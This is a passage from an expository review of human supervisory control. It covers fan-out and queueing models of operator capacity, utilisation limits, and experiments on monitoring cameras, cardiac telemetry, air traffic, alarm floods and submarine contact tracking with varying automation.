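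The longest waits occurred when nobody had noticed a problem, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds during interaction. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these times do not carry over to real drones. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

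Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest drop under management by exception. Automating the weapons gave people less to do, but they still overlooked drones that needed a new plan. Operators whose display recommended changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, so in the busier session their drones waited longer in the queue than those of operators with the plain timeline.

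Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain. The percentages also describe a change in the formula's output. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment did not measure how many they could have handled.

The formula also treats all waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable for the unnoticed problems in this experiment, because Cummings and Mitchell counted them only while the operator was doing nothing else. It is less reasonable for queueing, because while one agent waits, the operator is busy with another whose interaction time is already in the formula. If all the waiting in the example were queueing, an operator with four agents would be busy for only 80 seconds of each 160-second cycle. The lower answer may still be a sensible limit if waiting is dangerous, even though the operator has not run out of time at that point.

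Waiting also grows with the number of agents, so a wait measured with four drones cannot simply be reused for seven.

### Agents in a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how the waits grow. Suppose each agent asks for help at random moments, on average once in 10 minutes, and an answer takes 1 minute on average. With five agents the operator is busy half the time, so utilisation, the fraction of working time in which the operator is busy with demands, is 0.5. In the simplest queue with random arrivals, where the answer times also vary randomly, the average wait before the operator turns to a request is

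wait = answer time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation).

This gives a wait of 1 minute for five agents, 4 minutes for eight and 9 minutes for nine. Adding the ninth agent increases the work by an eighth but more than doubles the wait. An operator who is busy 90% of the time has very little free time to catch up when requests bunch together, and an operator with ten agents has none. The basic fan-out formula, which leaves out this bunching, gives 10 / 1 + 1 = 11 agents.

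The average wait doesn't show how many requests wait a long time. In the same model, 4% of requests wait more than five minutes with five agents, 29% with eight and 55% with nine.

The mix of easy and difficult requests also affects waiting times. If every answer took exactly a minute, the average waits would be half as long. If instead nine requests in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes five and a half minutes, the average answer still takes a minute, but the average wait with eight agents rises from 4 minutes to 6.5 because other requests queue behind the difficult ones. An operator in that position would benefit from passing the difficult requests to a colleague.

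Real waits are often shorter than these because agents that have stopped to wait for help make no new requests. In a team of nine, if three agents are waiting, only six can ask for help. In the simplest queue, requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many agents are already waiting, which is roughly true of a telephone helpline with thousands of customers. If each agent instead works for 10 minutes on average before asking and then stops until it gets an answer, the average waits fall to about 0.5, 1.1 and 1.4 minutes for five, eight and nine agents.

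The waits are shorter because the agents are doing less work. With 11 agents, about 8.4 are working at any moment and the rest are waiting or getting help. With 20 agents, about 10 are working, and each request waits 9 minutes. Nearly doubling the team adds fewer than two working agents, which is the plateau that Olsen and Wood described. The longer wait estimates are more realistic when new problems can arise while an agent waits, as with a drone that keeps flying.

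These calculations also leave out which agent the operator helps first. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 robots, some of which fell over or dropped what they were holding and then stayed idle until a supervisor reset them. With the best rule for assigning supervisors, the robots achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as they did with the alternatives. The robots were also learning from the help they received, so shorter waits don't explain the whole gain.

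### The 70% guideline

A common rule of thumb is that operators should be busy no more than 70% of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, trace it to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who used a queueing model of air traffic control. In that model, delays rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70%, and a drone study in 2010 found a similar effect.

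In the simplest queueing model, waits are long enough to justify caution around 70% utilisation, but there is no sharp change there. The average wait is 1.5 times the answer time at 60% utilisation, 2.3 times at 70%, 4 times at 80% and 9 times at 90%. A sensible limit depends on how long the agents can wait. If each answer takes one minute, a wait of 2.3 minutes hardly matters for an agent drafting a report, but a drone heading for a threat could be lost in that time.

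Lee and colleagues found no sudden change at 70% in their own experiment either. They had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, with breaks between periods of work. The chance of an error rose in a straight line, from about 28% at a utilisation of 33% to about 36% at 90%. However, they calculated utilisation from the start of the latest break, so it rose the longer people worked, and the extra errors could have come from going longer without a rest. Every period also ended at about 90%, so the experiment does not show whether a whole shift at 60% is safer than one at 80%.

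*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found a similar trend among 74 people supervising simulated vehicles. The vehicles waited longer for attention when operators' utilisation was higher. But utilisation is difficult to measure outside the laboratory. A record of mouse clicks misses the time an operator spends scanning the display or thinking, so someone who appears busy 50% of the time may have little time to spare.

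Lower utilisation is not always better, since people can become bored. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, model an operator whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. They took the idea from the Yerkes-Dodson law, according to which people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. In their model, the best policy is to hold back a new task until the operator is free and their recent utilisation is at or below a threshold. They proved that this policy handles the highest rate of evenly spaced requests that any policy can sustain without a growing backlog. The survey *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes later models that lead to the same kind of rule. The threshold depends on how busyness affects speed, which may differ between people and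 jobs, so these results do not support a universal figure of 70%.

### When the measurements change with the team

To use fan-out, designers have to measure neglect and interaction times with a team of one size and apply them to a team of another. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether this works. Twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that simulated identifying something on video. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus robots lost.

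The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. But people lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four, so the most effective teams had between four and six robots. The best number within that range would depend on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

Neglect time increased sharply with team size. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. People with larger teams left the robots alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Interaction time fell by only 2.3 seconds between the smallest teams and the largest. The basic formula therefore gave a higher fan-out when the measurements came from larger teams. It gave an answer between four and six only with times from the six-robot and eight-robot teams. A designer who had tested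 only two-robot teams would have underestimated how many robots a person could handle.

Olsen and Wood's method of counting active robots had the same weakness. Adding wait times, as Cummings and Mitchell do, made the predictions more consistent but too low. A fourth method, which also accounted for how well each robot performed with and without attention, predicted three robots from all but one of the team sizes and five from the remaining one.

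Interaction time can also increase with the number of agents, because the operator may take longer to decide which one to help. If each additional agent in the first example adds 2 seconds to the original 20, the limit falls from seven agents to five. Crandall and Cummings did not find longer interactions in larger teams, but they did find that people became worse at choosing, with a smaller share of choices matching an estimate of the best one as the number of robots rose.

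The formula also treats agents as independent. Two robots may block the same corridor, and agents in parallel coding sessions may undo each other's changes, so helping one creates work with another. Sometimes a link between agents makes them easier to control. In an online game that Shahrokhi and colleagues ran, people used up to 500 particles, all obeying the same command, to push an object through a maze. Completion times rose only gradually as the number of particles increased from 50 to 500. Each command moved every particle, so adding particles did not add interactions. Commands to whole groups also helped one person supervise about 100 robots in a field exercise.

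Performance can also fall before the operator runs out of time for interactions. If agents never ask for help, interaction time is zero and the formula gives no limit, but someone may still have to watch them. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, 24 participants monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles without having to control them. Coventry University reports that five was a manageable number. The study also reports that earlier estimates for vehicles and robots ranged from two to 12, and attributes much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed monitoring with interactions of different length and difficulty.

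To address the weaknesses of fan-out, Crandall and Cummings measured three aspects of the team. Interaction efficiency is how much an agent's performance improves while the operator attends to it, and how long that takes. Neglect efficiency is how well the agent performs when left alone. Attention allocation efficiency is how quickly and how well the operator chooses which agent to help. They recorded the average and variation of these measures and used them to simulate the mission thousands of times with each team size.

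The simulations predicted how many objects a team would collect and how many robots it would lose, so a designer could see performance getting worse before the operator was fully occupied. The predictions followed the observed trends but were slightly pessimistic. They were less accurate for team sizes far from the one measured, particularly when the measured team had only two robots, because people choose and neglect robots differently in larger teams. Crandall and Cummings suggested measuring several team sizes instead of one. They assumed that the robots' tasks were independent and left dependent tasks to later research.

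Another way to deal with times that change is to keep measuring them during the work. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (2014) adapts the fan-out approach to predict failures in real time, using an eye tracker to follow where a supervisor of several drones is looking. The failures were damage to drones that crossed hazard areas, and the model also worked on variants of the original task. Such predictions could be used to warn a supervisor that a drone needs attention now, but a control room planner would still have to decide beforehand how many drones to assign to each person.

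## Control-room experiments with cameras, heart monitors, radar and alarms

A more direct way to find out how much one person can watch is to give people different amounts and see where their performance drops. Researchers have done this with security cameras, heart monitors, simulated air traffic and industrial alarms. If a camera operator sees one serious fight a month, comparing four screens with sixteen would take years using real fights, so researchers have to stage the events in these experiments, and do so often. Participants therefore expect something to happen soon, and are probably more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift.

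### Security cameras

In 1973 A. H. Tickner and E. C. Poulton published an experiment in which people watched television pictures of a prison and reported suspicious events. According to Stainer and colleagues, who recorded the eye movements of the police camera operators in Dundee, people detected 83% of the events with 4 monitors, 84% with 9 and 64% with 16, so the drop began somewhere between 9 and 16. The original paper's title mentions that the pictures showed "a great deal of movement", and people might manage more screens if the scenes were quieter.

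Giving one operator 16 monitors may still be worthwhile despite the lower percentage. Suppose each camera shows one incident a week. At these detection rates, an operator with 9 cameras would catch 7.6 of the 9 incidents, and an operator with 16 would catch 10.2 of the 16. Adding the seven cameras is therefore an improvement if nobody else would watch them. Two operators with eight cameras each would catch about 13.4 incidents between them. Whether the three or so extra incidents a week are worth a second salary depends on how serious they are.

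Stainer and colleagues cite a survey of 11 real control rooms in which each operator had between 27 and 520 cameras, with up to 175 feeds on display at once. Half of the camera operators interviewed said they were comfortable watching up to four screens, and 82% put their limit at 16 or fewer. Guidelines based on this kind of evidence recommend far fewer feeds than the surveyed rooms displayed, at most 16 per operator, or nine if the pictures contain a lot of movement.

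*On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays* (2017), by Stainer's group, reports five experiments with students on why more screens are harder to watch. In the first, 15 students looked at one, four or nine photographs of city centres and had four and a half minutes to find an object, such as a van or a chimney, that kept disappearing and reappearing in one of them. There was a brief blank each time, as in Rensink's experiment. The students found 99% of the changes with one photograph, 92% with four and 73% with nine. They also took much longer with more photographs. After 100 seconds they had found nearly all the changes in single photographs, but only about 70% with four and 50% with nine.

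These percentages could be too high or too low for a control room. The object vanished every second and a half, so a student who missed it had well over a hundred more chances to notice, whereas a theft on camera happens once. But the blanks hid the movement that a real camera would show.

The next two experiments tested possible reasons for the difficulty. Students found changes just as well when a photograph covered four times the area or was in four separate windows. It made no difference whether the windows showed parts of one scene or four unrelated places, such as a motorway and an airport. Students did better when they had less to look at. They found every change when they saw only the quarter of the picture that contained it, compared with about 92% when they saw the whole picture at the same size.

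The difficulty therefore came from the total amount of visual detail, which usually increased with the number of windows. One camera on a crowded square may be harder to watch than four on empty car parks. If so, limiting the number of screens only roughly limits an operator's load.

In the fourth experiment, a grey rectangle sometimes showed in advance which photograph would change. With this cue, the students found every change, as quickly among nine photographs as in one. The Dundee operators' knowledge of their city may have served as a similar cue. Stainer and colleagues also mention research in which untrained people did as well as trained operators at predicting from a single video whether a situation would turn violent. An experienced operator's advantage may lie mostly in knowing which camera to look at, and experiments with students and unfamiliar scenes don't test that knowledge.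 However, unlike an operator's expectations, the grey rectangle was always right, so the experiment did not measure how much a misleading cue would impair performance.

The last experiment varied how interesting the missing object was. Eight people clicked on the five most interesting places in each photograph, and the researchers removed either an object that at least six of them had chosen or one that nobody had chosen. Another 24 students noticed the missing object more easily when it was an interesting one, and the gap grew with the number of photographs. They found an interesting object missing from one of nine photographs faster than a dull one missing from one of four. An operator watching many screens may still notice a fight quickly but take far longer to notice an unattended bag.

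### Heart monitors

Many hospitals send the heart signals of at-risk patients to a central station, where a nurse or technician watches the displays and contacts the ward if something is wrong. Each watcher monitors between 16 and 72 patients, according to Veeva's *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*, a registry entry for a hospital study.

Segall, Hobbs and colleagues found no earlier research on how many patients one person could safely watch, so they ran a randomised trial (*Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, 2015). Forty-two nurses and telemetry technicians, whose job is to watch patients' heart signals remotely, each watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The displays showed recordings from real patients, and the participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would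 at work. During the session, one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping blood and the patient dies within minutes without treatment. The researchers measured how long each participant took to report it.

Segall and colleagues found that response times rose significantly as the number of patients increased. Watchers with 48 patients failed to respond within 20 seconds significantly more often than those with any other patient load, and they also did worse on their routine tasks.

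AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, cites a study as showing that watching more than 40 patients at a time causes significant delays. The figure probably comes from this trial, which is good evidence that 48 patients are worse than fewer but does not show that 40 is a safe limit. Nobody in the trial watched between 41 and 47 patients, and the increase in response times was a trend across the whole range of loads. Each group also had only eight or nine people. Even if all eight people in a group had responded in time, the true rate of late responses at that load could have been as high as about 30%.

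It also doesn't show why the watchers slowed down. More patients mean more displays to check, but probably also more events to write up and more calls to make. A watcher on the phone about one patient may respond late to another even without any difficulty following the displays. If the calls are the main cause of the delay, a hospital could give them to someone else and keep the same number of patients per watcher.

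The trial is more realistic than most laboratory studies of monitoring because the participants did this kind of work for a living and four hours is long enough for the vigilance decrement to set in. But each participant had a cardiac arrest to find in that time and knew that researchers were watching. Someone who has seen only false alarms for weeks might respond more slowly.

Patients also have to wait for help after the watcher notices the problem. In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) timed both stages in two units at each of three working hospitals. They staged 62 emergencies to time the watchers and 128 to time the response on the wards. Staff responded faster where the central station was on the same unit as the patients. According to AHRQ PSNet, one reason may be that a watcher on the unit can go and check the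 patient, which matters because many alarms are false.

More surprisingly, staff also responded faster where watchers went through an intermediary than where they contacted the nurse directly, perhaps because the intermediary was better at finding a nurse who was free. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier, and the participants' experience made no difference.

These comparisons are less reliable than those in the randomised trial because the hospitals already had different monitoring systems, and units that use intermediaries may differ in staffing or layout. Segall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate these influences. Still, the slower responses from busy nurses suggest that reducing the watcher's load will not help much if nobody on the ward is free to act.

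### Air traffic

Air traffic controllers have to notice when two aircraft are on course to come too close, and then decide which one to move. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, used eye tracking to distinguish failures to see from errors of judgement. They gave 24 university students an hour of training on a radar simulator, and each student then worked through six 16-minute scenarios. Three had six aircraft at a time and three had twelve. The scenarios also varied in complexity, depending on factors such as how many routes crossed and how many aircraft were climbing or descending.

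The students reported a much higher workload with twelve aircraft than with six, while complexity had a smaller effect. With twelve aircraft, they blinked less, spent less time on the flight-plan sheet in the corner of the screen, and had pupils about 1% wider. Across the six scenarios, the average number of blinks had a very strong negative correlation with the average workload rating (−0.94). This correlation is based on only six pairs of averages, so it does not show that a control room could use blinks to tell when a particular controller is overloaded.

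The researchers studied errors in detail in only one scenario, the most complex of those with twelve aircraft. It began with two groups of aircraft on course for a conflict, which meant they would be less than 1,000 feet apart vertically and less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally unless the student intervened. In the easy conflict, which would occur after 140 seconds, one aircraft was climbing towards the path of another. The difficult conflict involved three aircraft and would occur after 240 seconds.

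Only 8 of the 24 students prevented the easy conflict. They looked at the two aircraft for an average of 36 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for those who failed. Six of the eight solved it by changing the altitude of the climbing aircraft, which none of the others did. The 16 who failed gave only one command between them. Navia and colleagues conclude that most of them had not noticed the conflict.

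More students solved the difficult conflict than the easy one, although the paper gives the number who solved the difficult one as 11 in one place and 13 in another. Those who failed looked at the three aircraft for an average of 82 seconds, compared with 69 seconds for those who succeeded, but gave an average of only 0.7 commands, compared with 2.2. They had apparently seen the problem but had not worked out how moving one aircraft would affect the other two.

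More students failed the easy conflict than the hard one, possibly because both developed at the same time and the group of three aircraft drew attention away from the pair. The easy conflict also left less time to act. In either case, a problem that is simple on its own can be easy to miss when a harder one is on the screen.

These two kinds of failure require different remedies. Navia and colleagues suggest warning controllers about conflicts they have not noticed, and offering possible solutions to those who have noticed a conflict but seem stuck. But offering solutions can distract operators, as it did in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

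The evidence for the distinction is indirect, because nobody asked the students what they had noticed. Those who failed the easy conflict had still looked at each aircraft for about eight seconds, so some of them may have seen both without realising their paths would cross. The researchers did not compare these errors with errors in the six-aircraft scenarios, so the experiment does not show that heavier traffic caused them. All the participants were novices, whereas trained controllers scan the screen more systematically.

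### Industrial alarms

In a refinery or pipeline control room, an alarm tells the operator that something, such as a pressure, is outside its normal range and needs a response. The industry usually counts alarms per ten minutes. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published guidelines that set a goal of fewer than one alarm per ten minutes during normal operation, and described two as manageable and five as probably too demanding. For the first ten minutes after an upset, a serious disturbance to the process, the guidelines describe fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with. The International Society of Automation (ISA) later adopted similar figures in its standard.

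The *Chemical Processing* article *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by the engineers David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, describes two experiments meant to test these figures. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, commissioned them from Louisiana State University, where Harvey taught.

*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) describes an experiment in which 39 volunteers, mostly or entirely students, ran a simulated pipeline through ten scenarios, with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Each volunteer faced every rate twice, once with a display that listed alarms in order of arrival, coloured by priority, and once with a display that grouped them by priority. They responded equally fast at every rate up to 10. At 20 they were significantly slower, and they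 kept up their speed on urgent alarms by leaving the less urgent ones for longer. Grouping the alarms reduced the delay.

In the second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators did one-hour runs on the simulator. Since the students had shown no difficulty with up to 10 alarms in ten minutes, the professionals faced 15 to 30. The mix of alarms was also more realistic. It followed the industry guidance of 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low priority, whereas a third of the students' alarms had been high priority.

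The professionals averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms, and alarms began to queue at 30. The table lists these results beside the guidance.

| Alarms in 10 minutes | Industry guidance | Louisiana State experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Acceptable in normal operation | Students show no slowing |
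| 5 | Probably too demanding in normal operation | Students show no slowing |
| 10 | Upper limit after an upset | Students show no slowing, and professionals are about as fast |
| 15 | | Professionals take 19 seconds per alarm |
| 20 | Hard to cope with above this rate | Students slow down, and professionals are about twice as fast |
| 30 | | Professionals take almost 26 seconds per alarm, and a queue forms |

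The queue follows from simple arithmetic. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, one arrives every 20 seconds. If each takes 26 seconds to deal with, the operator finishes about 23 in that time and the backlog grows by seven. After an hour, about 40 alarms would be waiting. The real backlog was probably smaller if the 26 seconds include some time that alarms spent waiting. The professionals, like the students, protected the more urgent alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

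Tests with few alarms can hide the difference between students and professionals. When Strobhar and Harvey had professionals repeat part of the student experiment, the two groups performed about equally well at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A company that tested its trainees only with few alarms could wrongly conclude that they were as good as its experienced operators. Limits from experiments with students may also be too low for trained staff, at least in busy periods.

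### Is ten alarms in ten minutes too strict?

Strobhar and Harvey call the industry figures conservative. They think operators at a plant that meets the guidelines should be able to cope, and that experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), a journal article on the student experiment, instead recommends no more than one alarm per minute, or ten in ten minutes.

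Both positions are compatible with the data. Uhack tested 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes but nothing in between, so the students' limit could have been anywhere between 10 and 20. A safe rule would be 10, the highest tested rate at which the students did not slow down. The professionals kept up until somewhere between 25 and 30, which indicates what trained people can do.

However, the professionals had nothing to do except respond to alarms. Strobhar and Harvey point out that operators on the job also monitor and adjust the process, talk to colleagues and do paperwork, and that an alarm limit means little without an assumption about this other work. At 15 alarms in ten minutes and 19 seconds each, alarms take up 285 of the 600 seconds. If other duties take up half the operator's time, the operator is almost fully occupied at half the alarm rate that produced a queue in the experiment. At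 10 alarms, the same operator would have nearly two minutes to spare.

The limit also depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. In the simulation, the average was well under half a minute. If real alarms took a minute each, ten of them would fill the ten minutes, and the limit of 10 would be too high. In Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*, Strobhar describes seeing operators with three sets of procedures in front of them because alarms were going off on three units at once. Working through a procedure for one unit while two others need attention is likely to take much longer than 20 seconds.

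The EEMUA warning that five alarms in ten minutes is too demanding concerns normal operation, which can go on all day. At that rate, a 12-hour shift would bring 360 alarms. The professionals worked fast enough to handle five alarms in about 95 seconds, which makes the warning look overcautious, but their runs lasted only an hour and the students' only ten minutes. Neither experiment can show whether someone could deal with 360 alarms in a shift and still take the last one seriously.

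Members of the consortium that paid for the research would benefit from a looser limit, because removing unnecessary alarms is laborious. This is a reason to look carefully at the inference from "operators kept up in a simulator" to "the limits are conservative", though not to doubt the measurements themselves. Ten alarms in ten minutes is best understood as a cautious default for busy periods. It is too strict for trained operators who have nothing else to do and can deal with each alarm in 20 seconds, and it may be too lax for operators who have to diagnose each problem.

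At many plants, the size of the peaks matters more than the exact limit. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group, studied 37 operator consoles and found an average of 2.3 alarms in ten minutes during normal operation, only slightly above the guidance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that monthly peaks averaged between 31 and 50 alarms in ten minutes at 95% of the consoles it studied. Those peaks exceed both the guideline of 10 and the rate at which the professionals in Louisiana began to fall behind. An alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, preceded the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales.

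### Grouping alarms

Operators who cannot deal with every alarm need help finding the ones that matter. A display that groups alarms by priority helped the students do this, but the benefit was less clear for the professionals. Buddaraju found that their average response times were slightly better with the grouped display, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, 80% of the professionals preferred it.

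Strobhar and Harvey think the professionals may have had too few urgent alarms for the grouping to matter. The students had to find six or seven high-priority alarms when 20 alarms came in ten minutes, while the professionals had only one or two even when 30 came. The professionals' skill may also have made the display less important, and the experiment had only 25 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit. So the results do not show that grouping is useless to experts. It might help most in an emergency with many urgent alarms, which the second experiment did not include.

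Grouping alarms by priority also does not show which ones belong together. A single failed pump can set off alarms for pressure, flow and temperature, all with different priorities. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes experiments by the ASM Consortium that grouped alarms by equipment instead. The participants were 45 working operators from four plants at Secunda, South Africa, where Sasol makes synthetic fuels.

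Each operator dealt with six simulated floods lasting eight to ten minutes. Alarms arrived on average 110 times in ten minutes, or once every five and a half seconds. An ordinary alarm list is hard to use at this speed because entries scroll off the screen while the operator is still reading them. Only about 30 of the alarms in each flood were distinct, so nearly three-quarters were repeats. Hiding the repeats would reduce the rate to about 30 in ten minutes, which is still the rate at which the professionals in the pipeline experiment fell behind.

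The operators had to say where in the plant the problem was, which alarms were important and what had gone wrong. They worked with three displays. One was the ordinary chronological list. The other two added an overview with a panel for each major area of equipment, and one of these ordered the alarms in each panel from left to right by time. Before the test, the researchers taught all the operators to find the area that needed attention, show only its alarms, look for a pattern and then acknowledge the alarms all together.

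Operators who followed this method more closely recognised more of the problems on all three displays, and the benefit was greater with the time-based overview than with the ordinary list. But a better display alone was not enough, because many operators went back to their habits from work and used the new displays like ordinary lists. Ability may also explain part of the link between method and performance, since operators were not randomly assigned to follow the method, and those who learned it quickly may have been better to begin with.

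The researchers had not told the operators how well they were doing, and some who ignored the method believed it would have worsened their performance. Because they had noticed fewer alarms, they felt in control of the situation. Training that showed operators what they had missed would probably have persuaded more of them to change their habits.

Sasol then put the time-based display in a working control room for three months and let operators choose whether to use it. All the operators in one area used it, as did half of those in the other. They said it helped them connect alarms with particular equipment and tell new problems from old ones, and they asked to keep it. The trial shows that operators found the display usable during real shifts. It doesn't show whether they missed fewer problems with it, because nobody staged alarm floods in the working plant.

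## Naval experiments with sonar and contact tracking

The crew of a submerged submarine usually have to work out where other vessels are, whereas an air traffic display shows where each aircraft is. To stay hidden, the crew rely mainly on passive sonar, which picks up the noise of other vessels without sending out any sound. It gives a contact's bearing (the direction the noise comes from) but not its range (how far away it is).

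Michailovs, Pond and colleagues describe a simulated submarine control room in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*. Two sonar operators detect contacts and classify them, for example as merchant ships, fishing boats or warships. Two more operators estimate each contact's range, course and speed from changes in its bearing, a method called target motion analysis. Another operator uses the periscope when the submarine is shallow enough. The track manager decides which contacts matter most and checks the estimates, so that the crew know in time if a vessel is going to pass too close.

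### Why uncertain contacts need more attention

How quickly a bearing changes depends on both the contact's movement relative to the submarine and its range:

bearing rate = speed across the line of sight / range.

Dividing a ship's speed across the line of sight, in knots, by its range in nautical miles gives its rate of bearing change in radians per hour. A radian is about 57 degrees, so a ship 10 miles away crossing at 10 knots and a ship 2 miles away crossing at 2 knots both change bearing by about one degree per minute. The operator cannot tell from sonar bearings alone which ship is nearer.

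A bearing that barely changes is even more ambiguous because the contact may be far away, moving parallel to the submarine, or heading straight for it. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, non-experts often assume that such a contact is distant unless it is directly ahead, without testing other explanations.

The crew can find the range by manoeuvring. If the submarine changes its own speed across the line of sight by 5 knots, the bearing rate changes by about half a degree per minute for the ship 10 miles away and 2.4 degrees per minute for the ship 2 miles away. Dividing the 5 knots by the change in bearing rate gives the range. But the crew need several minutes of bearings to measure the change, and they have to start again if the contact changes course or speed during that time.

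An uncertain contact takes more attention than one whose position is known. The operator has to remember several possible positions, check which one fits the new bearings, and recheck estimates that seemed settled. These checks are slow, so the other contacts go unwatched for longer.

More contacts can also make each one harder to locate. Roberts, Stanton and Fay note in *Go Deeper, Go Deeper* that background noise from other vessels can greatly reduce the accuracy of passive sonar, as can conditions such as water temperature.

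### One person tracking every contact

Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his colleagues have run many of the experiments on this job. Their simulation usually gives one student the work of several crew members. The student watches a map of the contacts and a display of how sonar bearings have changed over time. Later versions have three tasks: classifying contacts from their behaviour, marking each contact's closest point of approach, and diving when necessary.

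In 2015 Loft's group tested whether situation awareness predicts performance on these tasks. They measured it with SAGAT, in which people answer questions while the simulation is paused, and SPAM, in which they answer questions while they work. Scores on each measure predicted performance even after the researchers accounted for people's own ratings of their workload and awareness. SAGAT scores predicted performance on all three tasks, and SPAM scores on only some of them. The SAGAT pauses slightly increased reported workload but did not harm performance.

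Knowledge of what contacts had done earlier predicted performance better than knowledge of what they were doing now or would do next. This may be because the map already showed current activity, while classifying a contact depended on its behavior over several minutes.

These results mostly compare different people, and someone with a good memory might do well on both the questions and the tasks. To detect overload during a watch, a navy would need to know whether a drop in one person's awareness predicts a drop in their performance. *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (2018) notes that theories of situation awareness and workload imply that it does, since awareness and workload are both supposed to change as a person works, but that researchers had little evidence for this.

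Awareness is also slow to recover after an interruption. In *The Chronic Detrimental Impact of Interruptions*, Loft, Sadler and colleagues (2015) blanked the display for 20 seconds while participants did something else, then restored essentially the same scene. Participants were slower to make correct decisions about engaging enemy contacts, and slower and less accurate at noticing changes of heading, even though these decisions came at least 40 seconds after the interruption. In the simpler tasks Altmann and Trafton studied, people took only a few seconds to resume. Someone who loses track of a whole scene has to work out again where the contacts are and how they relate to one another, even if none has moved.

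In 2016 Loft and colleagues tested submariners and students to study the effects of uncertain contact positions. Roberts and colleagues report that the two groups differed greatly in how long they took to understand the situation and in the quality of the picture they built. The students had only 17 minutes of training. Roberts and colleagues also describe the students as working individually and the submariners as a team, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

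### Automating part of the job

An obvious way to help an overloaded track manager is to automate some of the work. Chen, Visser and colleagues, including Loft, published three experiments on this in 2017. Their automation gathered and analysed information about contacts but left the decisions to the participants.

Automation that was always on improved performance and reduced workload. When participants could turn it on and off, it still reduced workload and improved performance moderately. A third version, which turned itself on and off according to how busy the task was, improved neither performance nor workload. Perhaps participants had to spend effort adjusting each time it switched.

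All three versions reduced situation awareness and made people worse at a task that was not automated but relied on the same information. A person who no longer has to follow a contact to classify it may know too little about it when another decision depends on its position. A designer who measured only workload and performance on the automated tasks would have missed both effects.

The participants had no significant difficulty when they returned to manual control, although the out-of-the-loop effect predicts some. One reason may be that they had kept making the decisions themselves.

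Monica Tatasciore and colleagues then tested automation that did more of the deciding, which researchers call a higher degree of automation. In their experiment, published in 2020, low-degree automation helped people gather and analyse information, while high-degree automation recommended a decision. Theory and earlier evidence suggested that the high degree would improve performance most but leave people less aware and less able to take over.

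High-degree automation improved performance more than low-degree automation, and it also reduced workload. Awareness and the return to manual control were no worse than with the low degree, and both degrees impaired performance on the non-automated task to a similar extent. Participants coped when they knew the automation was off, and also when the high-degree version gave bad advice. In this simulation, at least, withholding recommendations to keep people involved had little benefit.

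A 2021 experiment by Tatasciore's group compared automation that recommended classifications with automation that carried them out itself. The second version classified every contact correctly until the researchers made it fail late in the session. It reduced workload and, compared with having no automation, did not harm participants' awareness or their performance on the task left to them. But when it misclassified a contact, participants were less likely to notice than those who had been receiving recommendations. Their own classifications immediately afterwards were also less accurate than those of people who had worked without automation.

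Accepting or rejecting a recommendation at least makes the operator look at the contact. If the system acts alone, the operator has more time for other work but no particular reason to look. Whether the extra time is worth the reduced attention depends on how often the system fails and how much harm an unnoticed failure can do.

A high degree of automation does not always produce such good results in other jobs. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, used a simulated air traffic task in which the automation sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Participants resolved these conflicts faster if they had been using the lower degree of automation.

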